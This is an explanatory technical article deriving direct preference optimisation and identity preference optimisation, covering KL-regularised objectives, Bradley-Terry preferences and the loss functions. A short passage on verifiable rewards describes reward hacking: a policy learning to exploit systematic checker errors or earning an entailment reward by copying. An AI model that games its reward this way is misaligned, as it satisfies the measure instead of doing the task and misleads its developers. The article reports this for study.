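# Why direct preference optimisation cannot optimise arbitrary rewards, and how identity preference optimisation relates to it

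## The training objective, preference pairs and other kinds of reward

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and identity preference optimisation (IPO) are methods for fine-tuning a large language model on pairs of responses, one labelled "better" and the other "worse". Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues at Stanford University introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), and Azar, Rowland and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced IPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024). These and some related methods are called direct alignment methods. They use a single supervised loss in place of the separate reward model and round of reinforcement learning that developers used earlier. DPO and IPO both derive from the same optimisation problem, which determines much of what they can and cannot do.

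### The KL-regularised objective

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x. Reinforcement learning calls such a distribution a policy and writes it π(y|x). A reward R(x, y) is a number attached to a response, and the reference policy π_ref is a frozen copy of the model, usually as it stood after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the stage in which the model learns to imitate example responses. The aim is to find the policy that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

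J(π) = E_π[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E_π stands for the average over prompts from a dataset and over responses that π itself generates, so the first term is the expected reward. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the reference policy: the average, over those same responses, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two policies agree on every response, and it grows as π moves probability onto responses that π_ref considered unlikely. The KL weight β sets the price of moving away. (Azar and colleagues write τ for it.)

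Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the reference model. A reward model is accurate only on text resembling its training data, and a policy without a penalty can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The first reason is weaker when a program computes the reward, and some researchers omit the penalty. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, trained their code models without any KL term. Still, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, observe that most alignment methods optimise the KL-regularised objective under various names, and differ in where R comes from and what data the algorithm needs.

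### The optimal policy and the partition function

The problem has an exact solution on paper. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of his course on post-training, writes out every line of the derivation, and a short version goes as follows. Fix one prompt. Both terms of J are averages over responses from π, so they merge into one:

J(π) = E_π[ R(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) ]

Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

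E_π[ log( π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β)) ) ]

This has the form of a KL divergence between π and the expression in the denominator, except that the denominator is not a probability distribution, because its values do not add up to one. Dividing it by its own sum repairs that. The sum is the partition function,

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β)

and the repaired distribution is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

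The quantity to minimise now equals KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal (Gibbs' inequality), so π* is the unique optimum.

The best policy is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(R/β), then rescaled. Suppose a program earns a reward of 1 if it works and 0 if it does not, and the reference policy writes a working program 1% of the time. The formula multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β), so the same reward has more effect when β is smaller. With β = 1, the success rate rises to 2.7%. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000 and the success rate rises to 99.6%.

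The formula for the policy is hard to use because Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could write. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than 10^450 responses of exactly 100 tokens, which is too many to add up. Z(x) is also the average of exp(R/β) over responses from the reference policy, but estimating it by sampling is unreliable because rare, high-reward responses dominate the average. In the example with β = 0.1, the true Z is about 221, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% of programs that work. More than a third of the time, a sample of 100 programs contains none that work, and the estimate is 1. Matrenok and colleagues calculated that if rewards follow a standard normal distribution, a usable estimate at β = 0.1 would take roughly 10^40 samples. However, Z(x) is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it drops out of any comparison between two of them.

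### Preference pairs, the Bradley-Terry model and RLHF

The formula takes R as given, but nobody knows how to write R down for qualities like helpfulness or tone, so developers ask people to compare responses. Typically, the SFT model produces two responses to a prompt and a rater picks the better one. The resulting preference pair records the prompt x, the winner y_w and the loser y_l, but not how much better the winner was.

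Raters disagree, so Azar and colleagues treat each label as a random draw. They write p(y ≻ y′|x) for the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers response y to y′ for prompt x, and μ for the distribution from which the two responses were sampled. A dataset contains only the response pairs and the raters' choices, not p or μ themselves.

To get from verdicts to numbers takes an assumption about how they relate, and the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model:

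p(y ≻ y′|x) = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Each response has a hidden reward r, and the logistic function σ turns the difference between two responses' rewards into the probability that a rater prefers the first. A difference of 0 gives even odds, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Azar and colleagues note that r can be read as an Elo score, the rating used in chess. The model cannot represent cyclic preferences, in which most raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of the probabilities, so preferences fix r only up to a constant for each prompt. This does not affect π*, because the constant cancels there too.

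Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has two stages after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers first fit a reward model r, often the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, by minimising −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the preference pairs. This is ordinary classification, and the loss is small when the winner y_w receives a clearly higher reward than the loser y_l. They then replace R in J with the fitted r and maximise J by reinforcement learning.

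Errors in the reward model carry over into the policy trained on it. *Contrastive Policy Gradient* (Flet-Berliac, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) describes a reward model trained at Cohere on human comparisons of summaries. It ranked 89.1% of the training pairs as the raters had, but only 72.8% of the validation pairs. Direct alignment methods skip the reward model and apply a loss to the pairs themselves. DPO uses the same logistic loss as reward-model training, with log(π/π_ref) in place of the reward.

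### On-policy and offline data

The second stage of RLHF is costly for a reason already visible in the objective: E_π averages over responses from the very policy that is in training. Policy-gradient methods climb J by following its gradient, which for one prompt is

∇J(π) = E_π[ (R(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − b) · ∇log π(y|x) ]

Here b is a baseline, commonly an estimate of the average reward. In practice the model generates responses, a reward function scores them, and the update makes responses that score above the baseline more likely and those below it less likely. Because the update changes π, an average over the old policy's responses no longer estimates the new gradient. The next step therefore needs on-policy data, meaning responses from the current policy. Offline data are a fixed collection gathered beforehand.

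Importance sampling is the standard statistical correction for using the wrong sample. It weights each response by π(y|x)/μ(y|x), but it works badly for long texts because the weight is a product over tokens. If the policy makes each of 200 tokens 2% more likely than μ does, the weight is above 50, and a handful of such responses can dominate a batch. Flet-Berliac and colleagues also object that μ(y|x) is unknown if people wrote the responses.

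Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the algorithm most closely associated with RLHF. As described in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), it takes several gradient steps on each batch of samples before drawing a new batch. It clips the probability ratio between the new and old policies, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2, which removes the incentive to move further on old data. The paper tested this on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The clipped version averaged 0.82, while the version without clipping or any penalty averaged −0.39, worse than random.

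*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops the second network that PPO trains to estimate the baseline. GRPO instead generates a group of responses to the same question and uses their mean reward as the baseline. This reduces the computation needed for the baseline, but GRPO still needs new text throughout training. The published run drew 64 responses per question and made one update before generating more.

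A supervised loss is an average over a fixed dataset, whose distribution doesn't change as the policy does, so plain gradient descent works and the same examples can be used for several passes. Matrenok and colleagues call this policy fitting, as opposed to policy improvement. The formula for π* holds for each response regardless of its source, so one can fit a model to it on old data, new data or a mixture. Coverage still matters, however. The proof by Azar and colleagues that the IPO loss has a unique minimum assumes that μ and π_ref give positive probability to the same responses. Even when this assumption holds, the dataset may contain very few good responses.

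None of this depends on the kind of reward. For example, a test suite can score a program from an existing dataset as easily as one the model has just written.

### Rewards that do not come from preferences

Some tasks can be scored without asking anyone to compare outputs, and code is the clearest case. *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) ran each generated program on the unit tests for its problem, which check whether the program gives the right output for a given input. A program received −1 if it did not compile, −0.6 if it crashed, −0.3 if it ran but failed a test, and +1 if it passed every test.

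Li and colleagues define the two simpler versions now in common use. The pass rate is the fraction of a problem's tests that the program passes, while the binary reward is 1 if it passes all of them and 0 otherwise. A program that passes nine tests out of ten therefore has a pass rate of 0.9 and a binary reward of 0. A machine computes both rewards by executing the code, without a learned model.

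The binary reward can be too sparse to learn from. If no sampled program passes every test, they all score 0 and the update can't favour any of them. The pass rate gives partial credit. In one of Li and colleagues' training runs, 47.2% of programs had an intermediate score, counting only groups whose rewards were not all equal. But these scores may not reflect how close a program is to a correct solution, since a brute-force program can pass most tests and a nearly correct one with a small bug can fail most of them. In their experiments with GRPO and a similar algorithm, the pass rate did not reliably produce better final models than the binary reward.

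In mathematics, the reward usually depends on whether the model's final answer matches a known one. *Tulu 3* (2024) named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function, which gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the same method on a larger scale. The model had to put its final answer in a specified format, such as inside a box, so that a rule could check it, and a second reward of equal weight enforced the formatting.

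The checkers that assign this binary reward make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) sorts them into false positives, where a wrong response earns the reward, and false negatives, where a correct one does not. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) counts both on 500 competition-style problems. A rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 answers and wrongly accepted none. It rejected 0.028672, for example, because the reference answer was the equal fraction 448/15625. A language model acting as judge wrongly rejected 81 answers and wrongly accepted 168.

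*Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) gives evidence that such errors are systematic, rather than random noise that averages out. One checker in its audit rejected every answer that was off by one when the number was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer from 10,000 upwards, because its tolerance was relative to the size of the number. A policy under training could learn to exploit this pattern. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that model-based checkers were more vulnerable to this kind of exploitation than rule-based ones, even though they were more accurate on a fixed set of answers.

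A faithful summary should follow from its source, which means the source should entail it. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) uses a graded reward based on this. An existing entailment classifier, which is a neural network, takes the source article and the finished summary, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to "entailed". A probability of 0.9 gives a reward of about −0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about −4.6.

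The entailment reward is also noisy, since the classifier can be wrong, and it measures only one quality of a good summary. A model can reliably earn it by copying a sentence from the article. Roit and colleagues expected such degenerate solutions and relied on a KL penalty for diverging from the original summariser to prevent them. They trained on-policy, generating new summaries at every stage.

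All of these procedures assign a number to a single response without comparing it to another. The loss of a direct alignment method takes a preferred response and a rejected one, with no input for that number. Flet-Berliac and colleagues object that direct alignment methods "cannot optimize arbitrary rewards", and they cite unit tests and entailment as examples of rewards that matter and do not come from preferences.

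## How DPO turns reward maximisation into a loss on pairs

The optimal-policy formula gives the best policy for a given reward. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO by inverting this formula to find the reward for which a given policy is optimal. A developer can then fit the policy directly to the raters' choices, instead of fitting a reward model to them as in RLHF. The first two of the derivation's four steps hold for any reward, including a pass rate or an entailment score, and preferences come in only at the third.

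### From the optimal policy to the loss

The first step is to take the logarithm of both sides of the formula for π* and solve for the reward:

R(x, y) = β · log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

The first term is easy to compute for a given policy, because a language model's log-probability for a text is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. The second term contains the partition function, which is intractable to compute.

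The second step removes it by subtracting the reward of another response y′ to the same prompt, which has the same Z(x):

R(x, y) − R(x, y′) = β · h*(y, y′)

Here h* is the log-ratio gap of the optimal policy. For any policy π, the gap is

h_π(y, y′) = log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − log(π(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x))

The gap h measures how far a policy has shifted the odds between two responses from those under the reference policy. At h = 0 the odds are unchanged, and at h = 0.69 the odds of y against y′ have doubled. If the reward is the fraction of tests a program passes, one program passes 90% and another 40%, and β is 0.1, the optimal gap is 0.5/0.1 = 5, which multiplies the odds by about 150.

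The third step assumes that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model. Substituting β · h* for the difference in rewards gives

p(y ≻ y′|x) = σ( β · h*(y, y′) )

The reward has disappeared from the equation, which now links the raters' behaviour directly to the optimal policy.

Nobody knows the optimal policy, so the fourth step puts the policy in training, π, in its place and looks for the π that makes the recorded choices most probable. This is ordinary maximum likelihood, and it amounts to minimising

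L_DPO(π) = −E[ log σ( β · h_π(y_w, y_l) ) ]

where the average runs over the preference pairs in the dataset.

The same steps work when raters rank several responses at once. Rafailov and colleagues give a version based on the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. A ranking carries more information than one pair, but it still doesn't show how much better one response is than another. For example, three programs with pass rates of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 produce the same ranking as three with pass rates of 1.0, 0.2 and 0.1.

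### What enters the loss

To compute the loss for one pair, a developer needs the prompt, the winner, the loser, β, and the log-probability of each response under both the policy and the reference policy. Neither Lambert's four-line implementation nor the one that Rafailov and colleagues published takes a score as input. The latter takes the log-probabilities, β, and two lists of indices that mark which response in each pair won.

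Suppose the reference policy gives the winner a log-probability of −45 and the loser −40, and the policy in training gives them −44 and −42. The winner's log-probability has risen by 1 and the loser's has fallen by 2, so the difference between the two changes is 3. With β = 0.1, the loss is −log σ(0.3), or about 0.55, down from 0.69 at the start of training. If the winner passed all ten tests, the loss is the same whether the loser passed nine or none.

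One experiment in the DPO paper discarded scores in this way. The task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier served as the true reward. Rafailov and colleagues sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and formed all six pairs from each set. The winner in each pair was the continuation that the classifier rated more likely to be positive. They had a score for each of the 100,000 continuations, but DPO received only the order within each pair.

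Across 22 training runs with different methods and settings, DPO still reached a higher average reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO used the classifier's scores directly. On this task, then, how the policy was optimised mattered more than having those scores. But this was an easy case, with a small model (GPT-2-large), a single smooth quality to improve, and every pair from each set of four available for training.

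### What the gradient does

The gradient of the loss shows how a single pair changes the policy:

∇L_DPO = −β · E[ σ(−β · h_π(y_w, y_l)) · ( ∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x) ) ]

Gradient descent subtracts this gradient, so the expression in the last bracket raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser. The factor σ(−β·h) scales this update. It lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how the policy currently orders the pair. The factor is 0.95 when β·h is −3, meaning that the policy has moved firmly towards the loser, and 0.05 when β·h is 3.

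Here, a policy orders a pair correctly if the winner has a higher implicit reward than the loser. Rafailov and colleagues call β · log(π/π_ref) the implicit reward of a response, and the weight compares these rewards, not the probabilities of the two responses. In the example above, the loser is still about seven times as likely as the winner under the policy, but the pair counts as correctly ordered because the loser's advantage was even larger under the reference policy.

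The weight does not depend on how much better the winner was. Training normally begins with the policy equal to the reference policy, so every gap is 0 and every pair has a weight of one half. For example, a pair in which a working program beat one that does not compile starts with the same weight as a pair in which it beat a program with a small bug. The weights diverge later, but only because some pairs are easier to fit than others.

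The weight is useful because it makes DPO push the loser's probability down less strongly as the gap widens. Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, which raises the winner's log-probability and lowers the loser's without this weight. On summaries of Reddit posts, the resulting model repeated the word "when" dozens of times in a row, which they blame on the unconstrained lowering of the loser's probability.

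The loss depends only on the gap, so it doesn't fix the probability of either response. Lambert points out that the winner can become less likely during training, provided the loser's probability falls faster. A program that passes all its tests could therefore win every comparison in the dataset, and the model could still become less likely to generate it.

### Which rewards a policy can represent

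Rafailov and colleagues show that writing the reward as β · log(π/π_ref) does not restrict the rewards that DPO can handle. They treat two rewards as equivalent if they differ by a term that depends only on the prompt. They prove that if β is positive and the reference policy gives every response a positive probability, each class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one reward of the form β · log(π/π_ref), where π is some policy.

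The proof starts with any reward R and its optimal policy π*. Subtracting β · log Z(x) from R gives an equivalent reward, since Z(x) depends only on the prompt. By the first step of the derivation, this new reward equals β · log(π*/π_ref). Only one policy gives a reward of this form that is equivalent to R. If two policies π and π′ gave rewards differing by a term f(x), then π′ would equal π times exp(f(x)/β) for every response. Both sets of probabilities add up to one, so the factor must be 1 and the policies are the same.

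A small case with unit tests makes this concrete. There are three possible programs, the reward is the pass rate, and β is 0.5:

| Program | Pass rate | π_ref | π* | β · log(π*/π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | −0.51 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.29 | −0.01 |
| C | 1 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

The last column is the pass rate minus β · log Z, which is 0.51 here. Anyone with access to both the optimal policy and the reference policy could therefore recover the pass rates exactly, up to that constant.

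If each comparison goes to the program with the higher pass rate, the preference labels record which program is better but not by how much. The three programs give the pairs C over B, B over A and C over A. Raising B's pass rate from 0.5 to 0.9 leaves these pairs unchanged but changes the optimal policy, which now writes B 48% of the time and C 39%, because the reference policy already favoured B. A language model could represent either the old or the new optimal policy, but the DPO loss cannot distinguish between them because the data is the same in both cases. The objection that direct alignment methods cannot optimise arbitrary rewards is therefore correct about the loss and its labels, but would be wrong as a claim about which policies the model can represent.

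### When DPO and RLHF have the same optimum

Azar and colleagues give two results on when DPO and RLHF lead to the same policy. Both assume unlimited data, so that the loss is an average over all pairs of responses, weighted by the true preference probabilities.

The first result, their Proposition 1, assumes that the Bradley-Terry model is true. Consider one pair in which raters prefer y to y′ with probability p. Its expected loss is

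−p · log σ(β·h) − (1 − p) · log σ(−β·h)

which is smallest when σ(β·h) = p. If p is 0.8, for instance, the best value of β·h is log 4, or about 1.39. Under Bradley-Terry, p is σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), so the loss for the pair is smallest when β·h equals the difference in rewards. The policy that is optimal for r satisfies this for all pairs at once, which makes it the optimum of DPO as well as of RLHF.

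Proposition 4 drops the assumption that some set of rewards fits the preferences exactly. If none does, one can still look for the rewards that minimise the Bradley-Terry loss. For any reward r, that loss equals the DPO loss of the policy that is optimal for r, because the reward differences equal the scaled gaps. Every policy is optimal for some reward, so minimising the DPO loss gives the same policy as finding the best-fitting rewards and then optimising for them.

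RLHF and DPO share an optimum, but it is not necessarily a good one. If three responses are equally likely to be sampled, and raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 0.7, then by symmetry the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same reward. RLHF and DPO then both return the reference policy, just as they would if the raters had no preferences.

Proposition 4 also requires that a best fit with finite rewards exists. If one response always beats another, there is no such fit, because increasing the difference in their rewards always improves the fit. DPO then drives the losing response's probability to zero, whatever the value of β. Raw data often fails this condition. Hu, He and Wipf (2024) note in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* that some public preference datasets contain just two responses and one label per prompt, so each recorded winner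 has won 100% of its comparisons.

Practical training departs from the ideal case in other ways. The derivation assumes that the policy can be any function, and Hu and colleagues prove that the link between policy and reward no longer holds strictly when training is constrained, for example by early stopping or weight decay. A separate preference model may also be the better estimator when data is limited. Zhang (2026) argues on theoretical grounds, in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, that an explicit preference model controls estimation error better than the implicit one in DPO. Using controlled experiments, Zhang also identifies the explicit model as a key reason why iterative versions of DPO outperform the offline one. The propositions therefore establish that DPO and RLHF have the same target, but not which of them gets closer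 to it.

### Other losses on the same gap

The logistic function came into DPO through the Bradley-Terry model, and other functions can take its place. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, start from the observation that learning a reward from pairs is a classification problem: given two responses, predict which one won. The natural measure of failure is the share of pairs in the wrong order. That is hard to minimise directly, so statisticians have long replaced it with smoother, convex functions. Any such function f gives a direct alignment loss of the form

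E[ f( β · h_π(y_w, y_l) ) ]

provided f slopes downwards at zero, so that training begins by favouring the winner. DPO, IPO and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), a method developed at Google, are three members of this family. In the table, u stands for β·h:

| Method | Type of loss | f(u) | Effect of a pair once its gap is large |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | logistic | log(1 + e^(−u)) | still widens the gap, ever more weakly |
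| SLiC | hinge | max(0, 1 − u) | none once u exceeds 1 |
| IPO | squared | (u − 1)² | narrows the gap once u exceeds 1 |

The β in this version of IPO is twice the KL weight τ in the original paper, so its target of h = 1/β equals the original's 1/(2τ).

Tang and colleagues extend the equivalence with RLHF to the whole family. For any f, the policy that minimises the loss is the optimal KL-regularised policy for the reward that minimises the same f over the same pairs. Changing f changes the reward the policy implicitly maximises, but the data still consist of the order within each pair.

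Their experiments suggest that the choice of f matters less than the choice of β. They trained summarisation models with six different losses over a range of β values and judged the results with an 11-billion-parameter preference model. All six losses showed a similar trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, with similar peaks. The squared loss did best at a β of about 1, while most of the others needed about 10. Part of the reason is that every smooth f is approximately quadratic near h = 0, where the logistic loss holds the policy to the reference about half as strongly as the squared loss does at the same β.

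Hu and colleagues define a still wider family of losses, which also allows functions other than the logarithm inside the gap. They prove that, under mild assumptions, any loss in this family that improves the policy on prompts where the reference policy is poor must also make it worse on prompts where the reference policy was already ideal. The loss applies the same pull towards the reference policy on both kinds of prompt, and cannot relax it for only one.

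SLiC fits the family only after some adjustment. The version that Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, applied to human feedback uses the loss

max(0, δ − log π(y_w|x) + log π(y_l|x)) − λ · log π(y_ref|x)

The gap does not include the reference policy. A second term, with weight λ, keeps the model close to its starting point by rewarding it for reproducing a target text y_ref. Tang and colleagues leave out this term and include the reference policy in the gap instead.

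Zhao and colleagues describe methods of this type as a way to align a model with an arbitrary reward, but the reward acts only through a ranking function that outputs 0 or 1. In one variant, a reward model scored eight candidate summaries, and the training pairs kept only the order of the scores. In another, the order came from a model that can only compare summaries two at a time. Human raters preferred the first variant to an RLHF model 56% of the time, and the second 66% of the time. Discarding the scores evidently did little harm here, but these scores came from a model that had learned from comparisons, whereas a pass rate measures something that no comparison supplied.

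The hinge loss can use a score in one place, the margin δ, which sets how far apart the two log-probabilities must be before the loss reaches zero. Zhao and colleagues fixed δ at 1, but according to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), it can also be a difference in score or rank. A winner that passed ten tests would then need a larger lead over a loser that passed none than over one that passed nine.

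## How the IPO objective and its loss are derived

DPO starts from a reward and needs the Bradley-Terry model to connect it to the raters' choices. Azar and colleagues derived IPO from the preference probabilities themselves, without assuming that a hidden reward determines them. The resulting loss is a squared error on the same log-ratio gap that DPO uses.

### An objective stated in preferences

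Azar and colleagues call their general objective Ψ-preference optimisation (ΨPO). For a single prompt, leaving x out of the notation, it asks for the policy that maximises

E_{y∼π, y′∼μ}[ Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The policy generates a response y, which is compared with a response y′ sampled from the distribution μ. Ψ can be any non-decreasing function of the preference probability, and it determines how much a given probability that y is preferred to y′ contributes to the objective. The KL penalty is the same as in RLHF.

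Averaging over the opponents turns the first term into an ordinary reward for a single response:

g(y) = E_{y′∼μ}[ Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)) ]

The formula for the optimal policy therefore applies with g in place of R:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(g(y)/β)

The sign ∝ stands for "equal up to the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one".

RLHF is the case where Ψ is the log-odds, Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)). This function is the inverse of the logistic function σ, so if the Bradley-Terry model holds, Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)) is r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ gives r(y) minus the mean reward under μ. The mean is the same for every y, so it does not affect the best policy and can be dropped, which leaves the RLHF objective. DPO has the same optimum under Bradley-Terry, so both methods maximise the average log-odds of beating a response from μ.

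### Why DPO can lose its regularisation

Log-odds magnify small differences in probability near 0 and 1. Raising a response's chance of winning from 99% to 99.9% increases its log-odds about as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. At a probability of exactly 1, the log-odds reward is infinite, so no finite penalty can offset it.

The effect on the policy is easiest to see for one pair. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, show that under Bradley-Terry the optimum of both DPO and RLHF multiplies the reference policy's odds between two responses by

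(p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

where p is the share of raters who prefer the first. With a heavy penalty of β = 10, the factor is 1.15 if 80% of raters prefer the first response and 1.58 if 99% do. If all of them do, the factor is infinite, and it stays infinite at β = 100 or β = 1,000. The penalty gets weaker as the raters get closer to unanimous, and at unanimity it vanishes.

True unanimity among raters may be rare, but small samples of their labels are often unanimous. Suppose 80% of all raters would prefer y to y′. If a dataset has three labels for this pair, all three will favour y about half the time, and if it has only one label, the result is always unanimous. The DPO loss uses the observed preference rate as if it were the true one, so its minimum gives the losing response a probability of zero. Chen, Malladi and colleagues warn against confusing true unanimity with the unanimity of a single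 label. In the single-label case, they say, the solution is a better estimate of p, which requires more labels.

In theory, RLHF faces the same infinite rewards. Azar and colleagues argue that it works better in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which makes it underfit the data. The rewards therefore stay finite, and the KL penalty can still keep the policy close to the reference. DPO has no reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection, though early stopping can replace some of it. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) likewise attributes the reference policy's remaining influence on DPO models to implicit constraints in training.

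### The optimum with Ψ as the identity

The remedy is a Ψ with an upper limit, and the simplest one is the identity, Ψ(q) = q. The reward g(y) then becomes the win probability,

p(y ≻ μ) = E_{y′∼μ}[ p(y ≻ y′) ]

which is the chance that a rater prefers y to a response drawn from μ. IPO maximises the average of this quantity under the policy, minus the KL penalty, and its optimum is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(p(y ≻ μ)/β)

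Win probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so those of two responses can differ by at most 1. The optimal policy therefore never multiplies the odds between the responses by more than exp(1/β), however one-sided the labels are. This limit is 2.7 at β = 1 and 1.1 at β = 10.

Suppose μ produces three responses, A, B and C, equally often, and raters always prefer A to B, B to C and A to C. When A is compared with a response drawn from μ, that response is also A a third of the time, which counts as a win probability of 0.5. A always beats B and C, so its overall win probability is (0.5 + 1 + 1)/3 = 5/6. The same calculation gives 1/2 for B and 1/6 for C.

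One could now train a model to estimate p(y ≻ μ) and maximise that estimate by reinforcement learning. Azar and colleagues wanted to avoid both steps, as DPO does, so they looked for a loss that uses the preference pairs directly.

### From the optimum to a squared loss

As in the derivation of DPO, comparing two responses removes the partition function. Taking logarithms of the optimum for y and y′ and subtracting gives

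h*(y, y′) = ( p(y ≻ μ) − p(y′ ≻ μ) ) / β

Each pair of responses has one such equation, and the optimal policy satisfies all of them. In the example, the gaps between A and B and between B and C should each be 1/(3β), and the gap between A and C should be 2/(3β).

DPO would now put the gap inside a logistic function. IPO instead treats the equations as a regression problem and penalises the squared amount by which a policy misses them:

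L(π) = E_{y,y′∼μ}[ ( h_π(y, y′) − (p(y ≻ μ) − p(y′ ≻ μ))/β )² ]

This loss is zero at π*, but it is not yet usable because the win probabilities are unknown. Estimating even one of them would take many comparisons of the same response with different opponents, and a typical dataset compares each response only once.

### Replacing the win probabilities with one label

Let I(y, y′) be 1 if the rater preferred y and 0 if the rater preferred y′. Proposition 3 in the IPO paper states that L(π) equals

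E_{y,y′∼μ}[ ( h_π(y, y′) − I(y, y′)/β )² ]

up to a constant that does not depend on the policy. The two losses have the same minimum, and the second needs only the recorded choice.

This is surprising because the label is the wrong target for any particular pair, even on average. In the example, the rater always prefers A to B, so the label sets a target gap of 1/β, but the correct gap is 1/(3β). The errors cancel only when the loss averages over all pairs and both orders.

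Let u(y) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), so that h_π(y, y′) = u(y) − u(y′), and let q(y) = p(y ≻ μ). Expanding the square in either loss gives h_π², which is the same in both, a term that doesn't depend on the policy and so doesn't affect the minimiser, and a cross-term. The two losses are therefore equivalent if their cross-terms are equal.

In the loss with labels, the cross-term is the average of u(y)·I − u(y′)·I. For a fixed y, the label averaged over opponents is q(y). For a fixed y′, the label is 1 whenever y′ loses, which happens with probability 1 − q(y′). The average is therefore

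E[u(y)·q(y)] − E[u(y′)·(1 − q(y′))] = E[ (2q(y) − 1)·u(y) ]

The last step uses the fact that y and y′ have the same distribution, so the two averages can merge.

In the loss with win probabilities, the cross-term is the average of (u(y) − u(y′))·(q(y) − q(y′)). Because y and y′ are independent, this expands to 2E[u·q] − 2E[u]·E[q]. E[q] is one half, since two responses from the same source are equally likely to win. The result is again E[(2q(y) − 1)·u(y)], so the two losses agree.

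The proof requires both responses in a pair to be drawn independently from the same μ. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, make the same assumption when they rederive the loss, giving a pair of responses i and j the probability μ_i · μ_j. If the data violate this assumption, the loss still has a minimum, but the policy at that minimum no longer maximises win probability minus the KL penalty.

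Many common ways of building a dataset violate the assumption that the two answers to a prompt are independent draws from a single distribution. A developer might pair a strong model's answer with a weak model's, or the best of eight samples with the worst. UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, contains answers from four different language models for each prompt. The proposition does not address how much this matters for a language model.

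### Averaging the two orders of a pair

A recorded pair can enter the loss in two ways: as (y_w, y_l) with label 1, or as (y_l, y_w) with label 0. Using both reduces the variance of the estimate. Swapping the responses only changes the sign of the gap, which disappears in the square, so with h short for h_π(y_w, y_l) the average of the two terms is

½ · [ (h − 1/β)² + h² ] = ( h − 1/(2β) )² + 1/(4β²)

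The last term is a constant. What remains is the IPO loss:

L_IPO(π) = E[ ( h_π(y_w, y_l) − 1/(2β) )² ]

The label gives a target of 1/β for the pair in one order and 0 in the other, and 1/(2β) is the midpoint of the two. Training moves the gap of every pair towards this constant. At β = 0.1 the target is 5, so a pair with a gap of 3 has a loss of (3 − 5)² = 4, and the update widens the gap. At β = 0.25 the target is 2, so the update narrows it.

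As in DPO, nothing in the loss depends on how much better the winner was.

In the example with A, B and C, a constant target still leads to different gaps. The three gaps cannot all equal the target of 1/(2β), because the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two. The least-squares compromise is 1/(3β) for A and B, 1/(3β) for B and C, and 2/(3β) for A and C. These are the values that the win probabilities imply.

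That compromise depends on which pairs the dataset contains. Suppose raters compare A with B and B with C equally often, but never A with C. The gaps for both recorded pairs can then equal 1/(2β), which brings the loss to zero and makes the gap between A and C 1/β. A and C each make up a quarter of the responses, and B makes up half. Drawing both responses in each pair independently, in those proportions, would give A and C a gap of 0.75/β. The raters' opinions and the share of each response are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how the responses were paired.

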